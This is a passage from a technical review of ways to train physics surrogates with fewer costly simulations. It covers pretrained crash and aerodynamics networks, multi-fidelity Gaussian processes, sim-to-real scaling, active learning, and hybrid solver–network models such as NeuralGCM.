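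Crashtral is a transformer, a type of neural network that compares pieces of its input, called tokens, with one another. If each of a million mesh elements were a token, the network would have to compare a trillion pairs, which is impractical. Crashtral therefore groups neighbouring elements of a part into patches of up to 128 and makes each patch a token. This reduces a million elements to about 10,000 tokens, or 100 million pairs. Each vehicle part, weld, bolt and glued joint also gets a token. The joint tokens exchange information with the patches they connect, which matters because loads pass between parts through the joints.

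The network predicts the crash from coarse to fine:

1. It moves each part as a rigid body.
2. It moves and bends the patches within each part.
3. It corrects the position of each node, the points where elements meet.

The network can predict any moment of the crash directly, without first predicting the earlier ones, so errors do not build up from one time step to the next. The tokens may also help it transfer what it has learned between vehicles, because a truck and a small car differ in most of their overall dimensions but are both made of folded sheet metal and welds.

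Crashtral's largest reduction in training data came when it was adapted to a finer mesh than any in its pretraining data. Mistral reports that this took one-eighteenth of the data needed to train from scratch. Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*, adds that the mesh was ten times finer and the error about 3%. Faisal also reports that Crashtral needed 44 simulations for an unfamiliar truck, 59% fewer than the 108 needed by a network for that vehicle alone. In its announcement, Mistral says only that new vehicles take "far fewer simulations".

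Crashtral is of little use on a new vehicle without fine-tuning. Razzaq reports that its error in predicted movement was 106.2 millimetres on an unseen pickup, too large for an engineer to tell whether the pedals would reach the driver's feet. Fine-tuning on 100 simulations reduced the error to 16.9 millimetres. On another pickup, networks of the same design had errors of 7 to 8 millimetres after training on that vehicle alone.

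Eight vehicles may be too few. In PhysicsX's test, pretraining on 12 cars gave only a modest improvement, even though each car came in many variants. However, Mistral found that Crashtral kept improving with more data and larger networks, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the most accurate.

These results also come from Mistral itself. The company plans to release the network's weights in January 2027, which will let other researchers repeat the tests, and Faisal reports that the car maker Stellantis is already trying the network on its own crash data. The network covers only frontal impacts so far. Brandstetter, who co-wrote *Fluid Intelligence* and is now a vice president at Mistral, has cautioned that one model may not work across many engineering fields. Dotson (2026) explains in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*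 that a network that is good at crashes may not suit aerospace or chip design.

### Learning from invented motion

Networks can be pretrained on three-dimensional models of cars, aircraft and other objects, which are more plentiful and easier to obtain than simulations. But *GeoPT* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining on shapes alone can make a network worse at physics. PhysicsX had little success when it tried to adapt Dora-VAE, a network pretrained on many kinds of shapes, to predict air flow.

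The flow around an object depends on more than its shape. A saloon car's wake is behind the boot when it drives forwards and in front of the bonnet when it reverses, although its shape is the same. Training a network only to describe shapes does not require it to learn which surfaces face the wind.

GeoPT adds invented motion to the shapes. Particles follow synthetic paths around an object, and the network trains on these. The motion does not have to obey the laws of air flow or of bending metal, so a computer can generate it without a solver. Wu and colleagues pretrained GeoPT on more than a million such samples, then fine-tuned it on simulations of cars, aircraft, ships and crashes. It needed 20% to 60% fewer simulations and trained about twice as fast. (MIT News gives the saving as "up to 60 percent", which is the top of the range.)

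Pretraining on incorrect physics can help because the network learns a skill that it also needs for real physics. The path of a particle moving towards a car depends on the surfaces in its way, which differ with the direction it comes from. To predict that path, a network has to combine shape with direction and relate points in space to distant parts of the surface. It has to do the same to predict where a wake forms or which end of a vehicle crumples first. During fine-tuning, it still has to learn everything specific to air, such as how the flow slows before it reaches the nose and swirls behind the boot.

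This explanation also suggests that invented motion should help a lot when a quantity depends mainly on direction and visible shape, but less when it depends on something the particles do not represent, such as the strength of a weld. Even so, a 20% saving can be worthwhile when the pretraining data is so easy to produce. PhysicsX is exploring a similar combination of varied shapes and easily generated synthetic physics.

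### Half the budget on a simpler equation

Ma and colleagues kept the solver but gave it easier work. The Navier–Stokes equation for the velocity u of a fluid is

∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u + ν∇²u − (1/ρ)∇p + f

The first term on the right describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. The second is the effect of viscosity, the third is the push of the pressure p, and f stands for outside forces. The pressure takes the most work, because its value at each point depends on the flow everywhere else, so a solver has to solve a large set of equations at every time step. Without pressure and viscosity, the equation becomes

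∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u + f

In two dimensions, one time step took 2.775 seconds with the full equation and 0.113 seconds with the simple one, so the researchers could run 24 simple simulations in the time of one full simulation. They used half the simulation time for simple ones. In the time needed for 100 full simulations, for example, they could run 50 full ones and 1,200 simple ones. The network trained on both kinds together, with a separate final layer for each. The tests used only the full equation.

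| Problem | Simple runs per full run | Error, full simulations only | Error, half the budget on simple ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 24 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Three-dimensional smoke plume | 3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Reacting chemicals | 3 | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (flame fronts) | 12 | 0.37% | 0.34% |

The method helped on all four problems, but the gains weren't proportional to the number of simple runs. It helped least with flame fronts, even though 12 simple runs took only as much computation as one full run. The simple runs for this problem left out its only non-linear term, which causes much of the complicated behaviour, so they contained no information about that term's effects.

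The method also reduced the error under every unfamiliar condition the researchers tested, by between 1.5% and 73%. The biggest improvement came when the two-dimensional fluid was five times as viscous as in training. The error was then 8.3% for the network trained only on full simulations and 2.2% for the network given mixed training. Mixed training also gave better predictions for smoke plumes that other researchers had reconstructed from real observations.

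The simplification used for flow would be a poor choice for a car, because pressure steers air round the body and causes most of the drag. An engineer could keep the pressure and drop only the viscosity, as in the Euler equations. But without viscosity, air follows the rear of a car too closely, so the network would have to learn about the wake from the full simulations.

### Whether pretraining pays for itself

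The reported savings leave out the cost of pretraining:

| Network | Pretraining data | New problem | Reduction in new simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX-Car-Aero-v1 | 33,203 RANS runs of 444 cars | SUV, new solver | About 80% |
| PX-Car-Aero-v1 | The same | DrivAerML saloon, new solver | 30% to 70% |
| Crashtral | About 40,000 crash runs of 8 vehicles | Unfamiliar truck | 59% |
| Crashtral | The same | Finer mesh | 94% |
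| GeoPT | Over 1 million synthetic samples | Cars, aircraft, ships and crashes | 20% to 60% |

The percentages are for different levels of accuracy, so they are only roughly comparable. The saving is greatest when the new problem is close to the pretraining data but hard to learn from scratch. A finer mesh meets both conditions, because the simulation shows the same crash physics in more detail.

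On the truck, Crashtral saved 64 simulations after pretraining on about 40,000. At that rate, engineers would have to adapt it to more than 600 vehicles before it saved as many simulations as it was pretrained on. But the pretraining simulations took relatively little compute. By Razzaq's figures, the full set of 55,049 simulations took about 12 million core-hours, or some 220 each. A detailed simulation that ran for 11 hours on 1,000 cores would take 11,000 core-hours, 50 times as many. If Crashtral saved 64 of these per vehicle, then after about a dozen vehicles it would have saved as much compute as its pretraining simulations took.

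At the prices that Ashton and colleagues assume, the 33,203 RANS simulations in PX-Car-Aero-v1 would cost about $146,000. If each of the SUV's hybrid RANS–LES simulations cost $52, the price they assume for an LES run, saving 135 of them would be worth about $7,000. To recover the cost of the RANS simulations, the network would have to save as much on about 20 other vehicles. Including labour would raise that number, since PhysicsX inspected the models of the first 260 cars by hand and repaired surfaces that had gaps or cut through themselves.

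A company that sells one network to many car makers can spread this cost. A manufacturer with a large archive of simulations is in an even better position because it has already paid for them, though someone still has to reconcile their formats and settings. A small supplier with neither an archive nor many new designs is probably better off using someone else's network. If the weights are public, it can do this without showing anyone its designs.

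All the reductions in the table are based on how accurately a network matches a solver, not a real car, so a pretrained network still reproduces the solver's errors.

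## Mixing cheap and costly data, and choosing the next run

A small supplier may have only a few dozen simulations and no pretrained network. Engineers built surrogates from so little data long before neural networks became common, mostly with a statistical method called the Gaussian process. Its predictions come with error bars, which help engineers combine quick simulations with slow ones and decide what to simulate next.

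### Predictions with error bars

A Gaussian process assumes that similar designs give similar results. A common choice for the correlation between the results of two designs is

r = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the designs and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly their results stop resembling each other.

Suppose an engineer wants the drag of a saloon at different angles of its rear window. She expects about 270 counts, give or take 10, and ℓ is 2 degrees. Her only simulation, at 25°, gives 280 counts. At 26°, r is 0.88, so the Gaussian process goes 88% of the way from 270 to 280 and predicts 279. Its uncertainty there is 10 × √(1 − 0.88²), or about 4.7 counts. At 31°, r is only 0.01, so the prediction is about 270 again, with an uncertainty of almost 10.

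With more runs, the same calculation takes a matrix form:

prediction = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

variance = s²(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k)

Here m and s are the expected value and the spread (270 and 10 above), y lists the results so far, k holds the correlations between the new design and each run, and K holds the correlations among the runs. Multiplying by K⁻¹ keeps two nearly identical runs from counting twice. Training mostly means choosing m, s and ℓ to suit the runs, which takes far less data than fitting the millions of weights in a neural network.

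In *Robust Property Design Under Composition Uncertainty* (2026), a Gaussian process predicts an alloy's strength from its composition and the length of its heat treatment. Simulations of 45 compositions brought the largest uncertainty in its predictions below 5 megapascals, which is small for metals whose strength is typically hundreds of megapascals. Each composition provided results for many treatment times, giving about 2,800 results in all.

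The method works poorly when a design has many parameters, because every run is then far from almost every other design. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ is 0.5. For two randomly chosen designs, a typical r is about 0.5 with 2 parameters and less than 0.001 with 21. A Gaussian process can use a separate ℓ for each parameter, so that unimportant ones hardly count, but it then has 21 lengths to estimate from the same few runs. *An Efficient Hierarchical Kriging Modeling Method for High-dimension Multi-fidelity Problems* (2023) adds that fitting the model can take a prohibitive amount of computing. (Kriging is another name for Gaussian process prediction.) The computing time for the standard calculation grows as the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long.

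Predicting whole fields is also difficult, because the formulas above predict one number at a time and a DrivAerML car has about 8.8 million surface pressures. Engineers usually compress the fields into a few typical patterns and predict the strength of each. This works if a design change makes a pattern stronger or weaker, but works badly if the change moves a sharp feature, such as a shock wave on a wing.

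The error bars also depend on the assumption that results vary smoothly. If drag jumps at an angle far from any run, a Gaussian process fitted to smooth results will give a narrow error bar across the jump.

### Correcting a cheap solver

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard way to combine two solvers in 2000:

y_high(x) = ρ · y_low(x) + δ(x)

Here x is the design, y_high is the costly solver's result and y_low is the cheap solver's. The number ρ rescales the cheap result, and δ(x) is the remaining difference, which *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) describes as the systematic bias between the two simulations. Both y_low and δ are Gaussian processes. Many cheap runs determine y_low, and a few costly ones determine ρ and δ. This saves costly runs if δ varies more simply with x than y_high does.

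In an invented example, an engineer wants to know how drag depends on the angle of a car's diffuser, the part of the floor that slopes upwards at the back. She runs a low-compute solver at nine angles and a high-compute one at 0°, 4° and 8°. The table gives the drag in counts above that of a reference car. To keep the arithmetic short, she uses simple formulas instead of Gaussian processes.

| Angle | Cheap solver | Costly solver | Parabola through the three costly runs | Corrected cheap runs |
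|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (costly run) | 20 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 1° | 14 | 25 | 26.9 | 24 |
| 2° | 10 | 17 | 21.9 | 17 |
| 3° | 9 | 15 | 18.9 | 14.5 |
| 4° (costly run) | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5° | 18 | 25 | 19.2 | 26 |
| 6° | 24 | 33 | 22.4 | 34 |
| 7° | 27 | 38 | 27.7 | 37.5 |
| 8° (costly run) | 26 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

For the last column, she assumes that δ is a straight line, a + bx. The three costly runs then give three equations:

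20ρ + a = 34

12ρ + a + 4b = 18

26ρ + a + 8b = 35

The solution is ρ = 1.5, a = 4 and b = −1. At the six angles without a costly run, the average error is 8.5 counts for the cheap solver alone, 6.3 for the parabola and 0.7 for the corrected runs.

At the prices Ashton and colleagues assume, nine RANS runs cost about $40 and one LES run costs $52. If she skipped the RANS runs and bought a fourth LES run at 6° instead, the best cubic curve would still be wrong by an average of 3.5 counts at the other five angles.

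### When the correction fails

The cheap solver in the example is inaccurate, but its error is simple enough that three numbers can correct most of it. *Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies* (2019) gives a similar case, in which a cheap function helps even though it approximates the costly one poorly.

Now suppose the air breaks away from the diffuser above 5°, adding 15 counts at 6°, 7° and 8°, and only the costly solver captures this. The costly run at 8° now gives 50 counts instead of 35. Solving the equations again gives ρ = 2.18, and the average error of the corrected runs rises from 0.7 counts to 3.7. The predictions get worse even at 1°, 2° and 3°, where the flow has not changed, because one formula must fit both kinds of flow.

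A common rule of thumb is that the correlation between the cheap and costly results should exceed 0.9. In the example, adding the jump raises the correlation from 0.96 to 0.98 but makes the method five times less accurate. *Finding Efficient Trade-offs in Multi-Fidelity Response Surface Modeling* (2021) also warns that a high correlation does not guarantee a benefit. A low correlation is still usually a bad sign. According to *Design optimization of semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), combining the solvers may not improve accuracy much if they correlate poorly.

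Some differences between cheap and costly results need a more flexible formula. *MF-Box* (2023) predicts how matter clumps in the universe, using cheap simulations and only three costly ones. The cheap simulations are more reliable at some scales than at others, so ρ has to vary with scale. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) describes an extension that replaces ρ · y_low(x) with a learned non-linear function of the design and the cheap result. This extension can represent more complicated errors, but it has more to learn from the same few costly runs.

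Combining solvers has sometimes produced smaller gains when models predict whole physical fields. *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (2024) found that models trained on data from two solvers did about as well as those trained on one when data was scarce or the low- and high-fidelity fields correlated poorly. For flow around one airfoil, with few high-fidelity runs, adding more low-fidelity runs improved the results only slightly.

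### Cheap solutions and known symmetries

Easily generated data can further reduce the need for scarce data when a network also learns the symmetries of the problem. Loh, Christensen and colleagues (2021) combined the two in a method called SIB-CL, described in *Surrogate- and invariance-boosted contrastive learning for data-scarce applications in science*. They tested it on photonic crystals, materials whose repeating pattern controls how light travels through them. The network had to predict the density of states, roughly the number of ways light of each frequency can exist in the crystal. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the pattern doesn't change the density of states.

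The training alternates between two tasks:

1. The network receives two altered copies of the same pattern, for example one rotated and one shifted. The training algorithm pushes it to represent them alike and to represent other patterns differently. This requires no solved examples.
2. The network predicts the density of states for 10,000 simple crystals with one circle in each repeating unit. Partly analytical methods can solve these exactly at very little cost.

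Loh and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on between 50 and 3,000 solved crystals with more complicated patterns. With 100 of them, SIB-CL's error was 4.6%, compared with 6.9% for ordinary pretraining on the simple crystals and 7.6% for training from scratch. To reach an error of about 5.3%, SIB-CL needed 13 times fewer solved crystals than training from scratch and 7 times fewer than ordinary pretraining.

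By these figures, the easily produced data alone saved a little less than a factor of two, and most of the saving came from the symmetries. Another test supports this. When Loh and colleagues removed the symmetries, SIB-CL did no better than ordinary pretraining. Training the other networks on altered copies also narrowed the gap, though SIB-CL stayed ahead.

The quality of the easily computed data mattered more in a second problem, predicting the lowest energy of an electron in a box. The accurate solver used a grid of 32 points a side and had an error of about 0.1%. The coarse solver used 5 points a side, had an error of about 10% and needed roughly 100,000 times less computation per step. With the coarse solver's data, SIB-CL needed up to 40 times fewer accurate solutions than training from scratch. In a two-dimensional version, the easily computed data came from a much simpler physical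 system, and the saving was at most fourfold.

Car makers should expect less from this method, because a car on a road has only its left–right symmetry.

### From simulation to measurement

The costly data can also be physical measurements. If a network pretrains on n simulations and engineers then fine-tune it on a fixed number of measurements, its error on the real system should follow

error = D · n^(−α) + C

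This formula has the same form as an ordinary learning curve, but n is the number of simulations and the error is measured against reality, so C is the error that more simulations cannot remove. Mikami and colleagues derived the formula as an upper bound on the error, under certain assumptions. In the full version, more measurements can reduce part of C, so C limits only what the network can learn from simulations.

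In *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on polymers. They pretrained networks on up to about 70,000 simulated polymers, then fine-tuned them on measurements from a public database. The measurements covered 607 polymers for density but only 39 for thermal conductivity. The pretrained networks clearly outperformed networks trained on the measurements alone.

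For thermal conductivity, the error fell quickly up to about 10,000 simulations and then levelled off. The simulated values had a slight bias and large random fluctuations. For the refractive index, the error was still falling at the largest n, and the fitted C was practically zero. But the error was falling slowly. The fitted α was only 0.0145, so a thousand times as many simulations would lower the error by about 10%.

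The results for density show how uncertain C can be. A curve fitted to the number of simulations alone suggested that the error would eventually approach zero. When Minami and colleagues varied the number of measurements too, they fitted a different formula:

error = (0.0192 + 0.338 n^(−0.265)) m^(−0.239) + 0.0535

where m is the number of measurements. With their 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements, this gives an error of 0.061. With unlimited simulations, it gives 0.058, an improvement of only 6%. Both formulas fit the observed range, but they disagree about whether a larger database would be worth having.

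The second formula also shows how many simulations one measurement is worth. At the current dataset sizes, one more measurement of density reduces the error as much as 221 more simulations would. A laboratory should therefore measure another polymer if that costs less than running 221 simulations. For predicting whether a polymer mixes with a solvent, one measurement was worth 109 simulations.

A larger follow-up, *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025), looked for the same pattern in every combination of 43 simulated and 61 measured tasks. For the 13 properties with both simulated and measured values, pretraining on simulations consistently beat training from scratch.

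### Correcting a surrogate in the wind tunnel

Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, applied a similar idea to an airliner wing. They trained a network on about 2,300 RANS runs of variants of NASA's Common Research Model. Its predictions matched the solver almost perfectly but differed from the wind-tunnel measurements, especially in the position of the shock wave on the outer wing.

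The tunnel data came from pressure-sensitive paint, which gives a dense map of the surface pressure, and covered 18 combinations of speed and angle of attack. The researchers froze the large network and trained a small one, with about 140,000 weights, to predict the measured pressure from the large network's internal description of the flow. They used 14 combinations for training, 2 for validation and 2 for testing, both at a 3° angle of attack.

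The average error in the final test was 2.3% of the range of measured pressures at the lower speed and 2.7% at the higher speed. Interpolating between the measured angles, without a network, explained 87% of the variation in pressure at the lower speed and 76% at the higher, compared with 97% and 95% for the corrected network. The network's advantage was greater at the higher speed, where a small change of angle moves the shock.

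Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula would add a correction to the simulated pressure. The small network can learn a more complicated relationship, and it needs few measurements because the large network already describes the flow. But all the measurements came from one wing, so Kulkarni and colleagues could not test whether the correction works on another. The wing in the tunnel also bent under load, by about 25 millimetres at the tip according to published measurements, while the simulated wing stayed rigid. The correction probably includes some of the effect of that bending, which would differ on a stiffer wing.

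Simulations helped less in *RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that pairs measurements of flows in a water tunnel and flames in a combustor with matching simulations. Networks trained on the measurements had errors 9% to 79% lower than the same networks trained on the simulations. Pretraining on simulations and then fine-tuning on measurements usually did better than training on measurements alone, cutting the average error by 10% for flow past a cylinder and by 18% for flow past a foil. The dataset has only as many simulations as measurements, so these results don't show how much a far larger number of simulations could help.

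### Choosing the next run

Most engineers choose their simulations in advance and spread them evenly over the range of designs. Active learning instead uses the results so far to choose the next run:

1. Train a surrogate on a small first set of runs.
2. Score a large pool of candidate designs by how much the surrogate might learn from each. This does not require the solver.
3. Run the solver on the candidates with the best scores.
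4. Add the results to the training set, retrain the surrogate and repeat until it is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

A Gaussian process supplies a score automatically. The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the widest error bar, as *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains. In the rear-window example, the engineer would simulate 31° before 26°. The alloy study used this rule for 20 rounds and stopped when no error bar exceeded its limit.

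An ordinary neural network gives no error bar with its predictions, so researchers often train two or more copies from different random weights and measure how much their predictions differ. When the predictions differ, at least one must be wrong, but they can also all be wrong in the same way, so the size of the difference is only a guide to the error.

Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers*, compared several scores on six problems. On the one-dimensional problems, they started with 256 random trajectories and doubled the training set in each round, choosing from a pool of 100,000 candidates. The best methods cut the average error by up to 71% compared with random choice. On two equations, these methods reached lower errors than random choice with a quarter as many trajectories. One was Burgers' equation, a simple model of waves that steepen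 into shocks. The other was an equation whose behaviour changes completely with its three coefficients, so some regions were much harder to learn than others.

Taking the candidates with the highest scores was sometimes worse than choosing at random. The top candidates tend to resemble one another, so running all of them is wasteful. Better methods add some randomness, or group similar candidates and choose from different groups. LCMD, one of the most successful, groups candidates using the network's internal description of each one.

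The chosen data also helped a different type of network from the one used to select it. An engineer can therefore use a small, fast network to choose the runs and then train a larger one on the results.

### Scoring by the PDE residual

If the governing equation is known, each candidate run can be scored by its PDE residual, which measures how much the surrogate's prediction violates the equation. Polanska, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026) call this physics-based acquisition in *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning*. The surrogate predicts a full trajectory for each candidate, and the score is the absolute residual averaged over all points and times. The solver then runs the candidates with the highest scores. Physics-informed networks reduce the same residual during training.

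Raw residuals cannot be compared between fluids, because the same residual can mean a small error at one viscosity and a large one at another. The researchers therefore divide each score by the residual of a solved example with similar coefficients.

Polanska and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation and on the two-dimensional compressible Navier–Stokes equations, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. It consistently beat random choice and reached similar errors with significantly fewer trajectories, but they show this in a graph and do not state how many times fewer. It did about as well as LCMD, the best of the other methods they tested.

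Musekamp and colleagues had earlier tried a physics loss as a score on Burgers' equation and found it no better than random choice. The difference may be due to the range of viscosities, which was a thousandfold in their test but only tenfold in the later one, where the scores were also adjusted for viscosity. Polanska and colleagues acknowledge that wide ranges remain a problem. For now, the residual looks like a good alternative when the cases are fairly similar, but it has not saved more data than LCMD, which does not need the equation.

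### When active learning gains little

Active learning helps most when the difficult cases occupy a small part of the design space. *Active Learning via Heteroskedastic Rational Kriging* (2025) points out that spreading runs evenly wastes most of them if the output changes only in one small region. Choosing runs actively gains little when all regions are about equally difficult. Teodoru and colleagues cite a comparison by Su and colleagues, who found no systematic advantage for active learning over evenly spread runs on 16 test problems.

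Choosing new runs with the wrong target can also improve accuracy in one range while reducing it in another. Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026), in *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, predicted the safety factor of earth slopes, which fail when it drops below 1. They started with 300 evenly spread analyses and added 300 more, either spread evenly again or chosen to make the training set cover all safety factors more equally. The second method improved predictions for safety factors between 0.5 and 1, where examples had been rare, but worsened them between 1 and 2, where engineers make most design decisions. The study did not demonstrate an overall gain across the two ranges.

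This method chose runs to spread the results evenly, not runs where the model was uncertain, so the experiment doesn't show whether active learning works in general. But Teodoru and colleagues also point out a flaw in an earlier study of slopes, which compared a surrogate trained on 5,410 selected analyses with one trained on only the first 300 of them. A larger training set would have helped however the researchers had chosen it, so a fair test would give both methods the same number of runs.

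Active learning also depends on the surrogate's estimate of its own error, which may be poor when there is little data. Musekamp and colleagues found no significant benefit for one network on the compressible Navier–Stokes equations, probably because its training was unreliable, although two other networks did benefit on the two-dimensional version. On some problems, active learning reduced the largest errors but raised the median error. That trade-off may suit an engineer who worries more about rare, large errors than about typical accuracy.

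Combining active learning with low-fidelity simulations, which take less computing, does not always help either. *Bifidelity Karhunen-Loève Expansion Surrogate with Active Learning for Random Fields* (2025) used 200 low-fidelity simulations and up to 65 high-fidelity ones. In a problem where the correlation between the two kinds varied sharply from place to place, choosing runs at random did about as well as active learning at first and better after about 45 high-fidelity runs.

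The delay from waiting for each result can outweigh the benefit of needing fewer runs. A typical DrivAerML run took about 40 hours, so 20 runs chosen one at a time would take about 33 days. A firm with enough computers could run 20 evenly spread designs at the same time and finish in about 40 hours. Choosing several runs per round shortens the wait, but runs in the same round can't be chosen using each other's results.

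## Models that combine a solver with a learned part

Engineers who train a surrogate usually know most of the governing equation already, yet the network has to learn that equation's consequences from examples. A hybrid model leaves the known part to an equation or solver and learns only the rest. In its simplest form,

dx/dt = f_known(x) + g_learned(x)

Here x is the state of the system, f_known is its rate of change according to known physics, and g_learned is a network that supplies the part of that rate f_known leaves out. A physics loss affects only training, whereas a hybrid has to run a solver on the known equation for every prediction, so it is slower than a surrogate.

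### A spring with unknown friction

Suppose a one-kilogram weight slides on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, and nobody has a formula for the friction. If x is the weight's distance from rest in metres and v is its velocity, then

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −4x + g(v)

An experimenter measures an acceleration of −0.23 metres per second squared when the weight is 5 centimetres out and moving outwards at 0.1 metres per second. The spring law gives −0.20 of this, so friction accounts for the other −0.03. If friction depends only on speed, this measurement gives the friction at that speed for every position, and ten measurements at different speeds trace the whole curve of friction against speed. Without the spring law, she has to find the acceleration for every combination of position and speed, which makes 100 combinations for ten values of each.

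Most of this tenfold saving comes from assuming that friction depends only on speed. If friction could also vary with position, there would still be 100 combinations of position and speed after subtracting the spring force. But the subtraction also improves accuracy, because friction is a small part of the total force. A 10% error in the friction changes the total acceleration by only about 1%.

The known law also extends to new cases. If the experimenter installs a spring twice as stiff, she changes the 4 to an 8 and keeps the learned friction, while a purely learned model would need new measurements. But the stiffer spring raises the top speed by about 40% from the same starting point, and the network was not trained on friction at the highest speeds.

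### Where the learned part goes

A solver is fast but inaccurate on a coarse mesh, and a network can correct its errors. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (Um, Brand and colleagues, 2020) alternated solver steps with a network that adjusted the velocity at every grid point. *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (Kochkov, Smith and colleagues, 2021) put the network inside the solver, where it set the weights for estimating velocities between grid points. A network can also add its correction to the equation as an extra force, an option in the flow solver *PICT* (2025).

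A network can also stand in for an unknown term. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, call an equation with such a network inside it a universal differential equation. One of their examples describes x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = γxy − δy

A universal differential equation for predators and prey included the prey's birth rate α and the form of the predators' death term, and a network learned how the two populations affect each other. Symbolic regression then recovered the missing terms in xy, the product of the two populations, from the network's output. Without the network, symbolic regression failed to find the equations from the same data because it needed rates of change, which are hard to estimate from sparse measurements. The solution of a universal differential equation only has to pass close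 to the measurements.

RANS equations do not specify how the eddies affect the average flow. A network can learn this whole effect or only adjust the coefficients of an existing turbulence model. The second option leaves less to learn from the data.

### Training through the solver

The simplest way to learn a correction is to train the network to predict the difference between single steps of the coarse solver and an accurate simulation. This often fails in long runs. Each correction changes the flow slightly, so the network soon receives states unlike those in its training data. Its corrections then get worse, which moves the flow even further from that data.

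Um and colleagues instead trained the network and solver together:

1. They started from a state of the accurate simulation, reduced to the coarse grid.
2. The solver and the network took turns for a number of steps, up to 128.
3. The training algorithm compared the state after each step with the accurate simulation.
4. It worked backwards through all the steps, including the solver's, to find how each weight had affected the errors, and adjusted the weights.

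The last step needs a differentiable solver, one that can also calculate how its output would change if its input changed slightly. The network now trains on states that its own corrections have produced. Training also penalises a correction that seems accurate at first but leads to errors 20 steps later.

For flow past a cylinder, the average velocity error over 500 steps was 0.146 without a network, 0.049 with single-step training and 0.013 after training through 32 steps. The training data came from six simulations at different Reynolds numbers, and the five test values lay between those, so the test required only interpolation. For rising smoke, Um and colleagues trained on 48 simulations and tested on clouds from smaller and larger size ranges. Single-step training reduced the error from 1.59 to 1.08, and training through 128 steps reduced it to 0.62.

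Adding noise to the inputs, which had steadied the orbit forecasts of Liu and colleagues, cut the smoke error by at most about 35%, compared with 60% for the longest training runs. Training through many steps gave no clear gain when random forces kept disturbing the flow, because the network could not predict them. In a three-dimensional flow, the error fell by only 22%.

### Thirty-two simulations of turbulence

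Kochkov and colleagues trained their hybrid on 32 simulations of two-dimensional turbulence at a Reynolds number of 1,000. The hybrid matched the accuracy of an ordinary solver on a grid about ten times finer in each direction. The finer grid also needs ten times as many time steps, so the ordinary solver performs 1,000 times as many cell updates. The network made each update about 12 times slower, so the hybrid was roughly 80 times faster overall.

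Without retraining, the hybrid was as accurate on decaying turbulence as a solver using a grid about seven times finer, and it did equally well at a Reynolds number of 4,000. The latter result relied partly on physical knowledge, because the researchers halved the grid spacing to match the theoretical prediction that the smallest eddies would be half the size. Purely learned networks trained on the same data performed best in a few tests, but they generalised poorly and their results depended heavily on their random starting weights.

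Thirty-two simulations is far fewer than the 2,000 to 5,000 trajectories that Bamdad and colleagues give as typical for neural operators, but each simulation had 4,800 time steps. That makes 153,600 snapshots in total, about as many as 1,500 trajectories of 100 steps. The network's output at each point also depends only on a small neighbourhood of that point, so on a grid of 64 by 64 cells the snapshots contain about 630 million local examples, although many are nearly alike. The data for a surrogate that has to relate the whole shape of a car to its wake cannot be divided in this way.

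*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review, finds that learned corrections of this kind have the strongest evidence among hybrid solvers. Most of that evidence is for accuracy and speed, and neither of these two studies measured how many simulations a hybrid saves.

### NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model from Google, combines a solver for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere with a network for clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same network is applied to every vertical column of air. The researchers trained the network through the solver on the weather record ERA5, starting with 6-hour forecasts and lengthening them to 5 days.

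NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a purely learned model, made the most accurate forecasts for the first one to three days. When both models were trained on data up to 2017 and tested on the next five years, GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the test dates moved further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

Weather data is plentiful, but none of it covers a much warmer climate, so simulating one tests a weather model much as an unfamiliar vehicle tests a surrogate. Kochkov and colleagues ran this test by raising the sea surface temperature everywhere in their model. The response was partly realistic with 1 or 2 degrees of warming but unrealistic with 4. Long simulations also often failed, and only 22 of 37 lasted the full 40 years.

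Later versions are better. One, trained partly on satellite measurements of rain, stayed stable over decades of simulated time, although its developers trained several copies and picked the most stable (*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, 2024). Chen, Leung and colleagues tested a version trained on rain measurements with seas up to 4 degrees warmer (*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, 2026). Global average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in conventional climate models, but warming high in the atmosphere and winds in the stratosphere did not.

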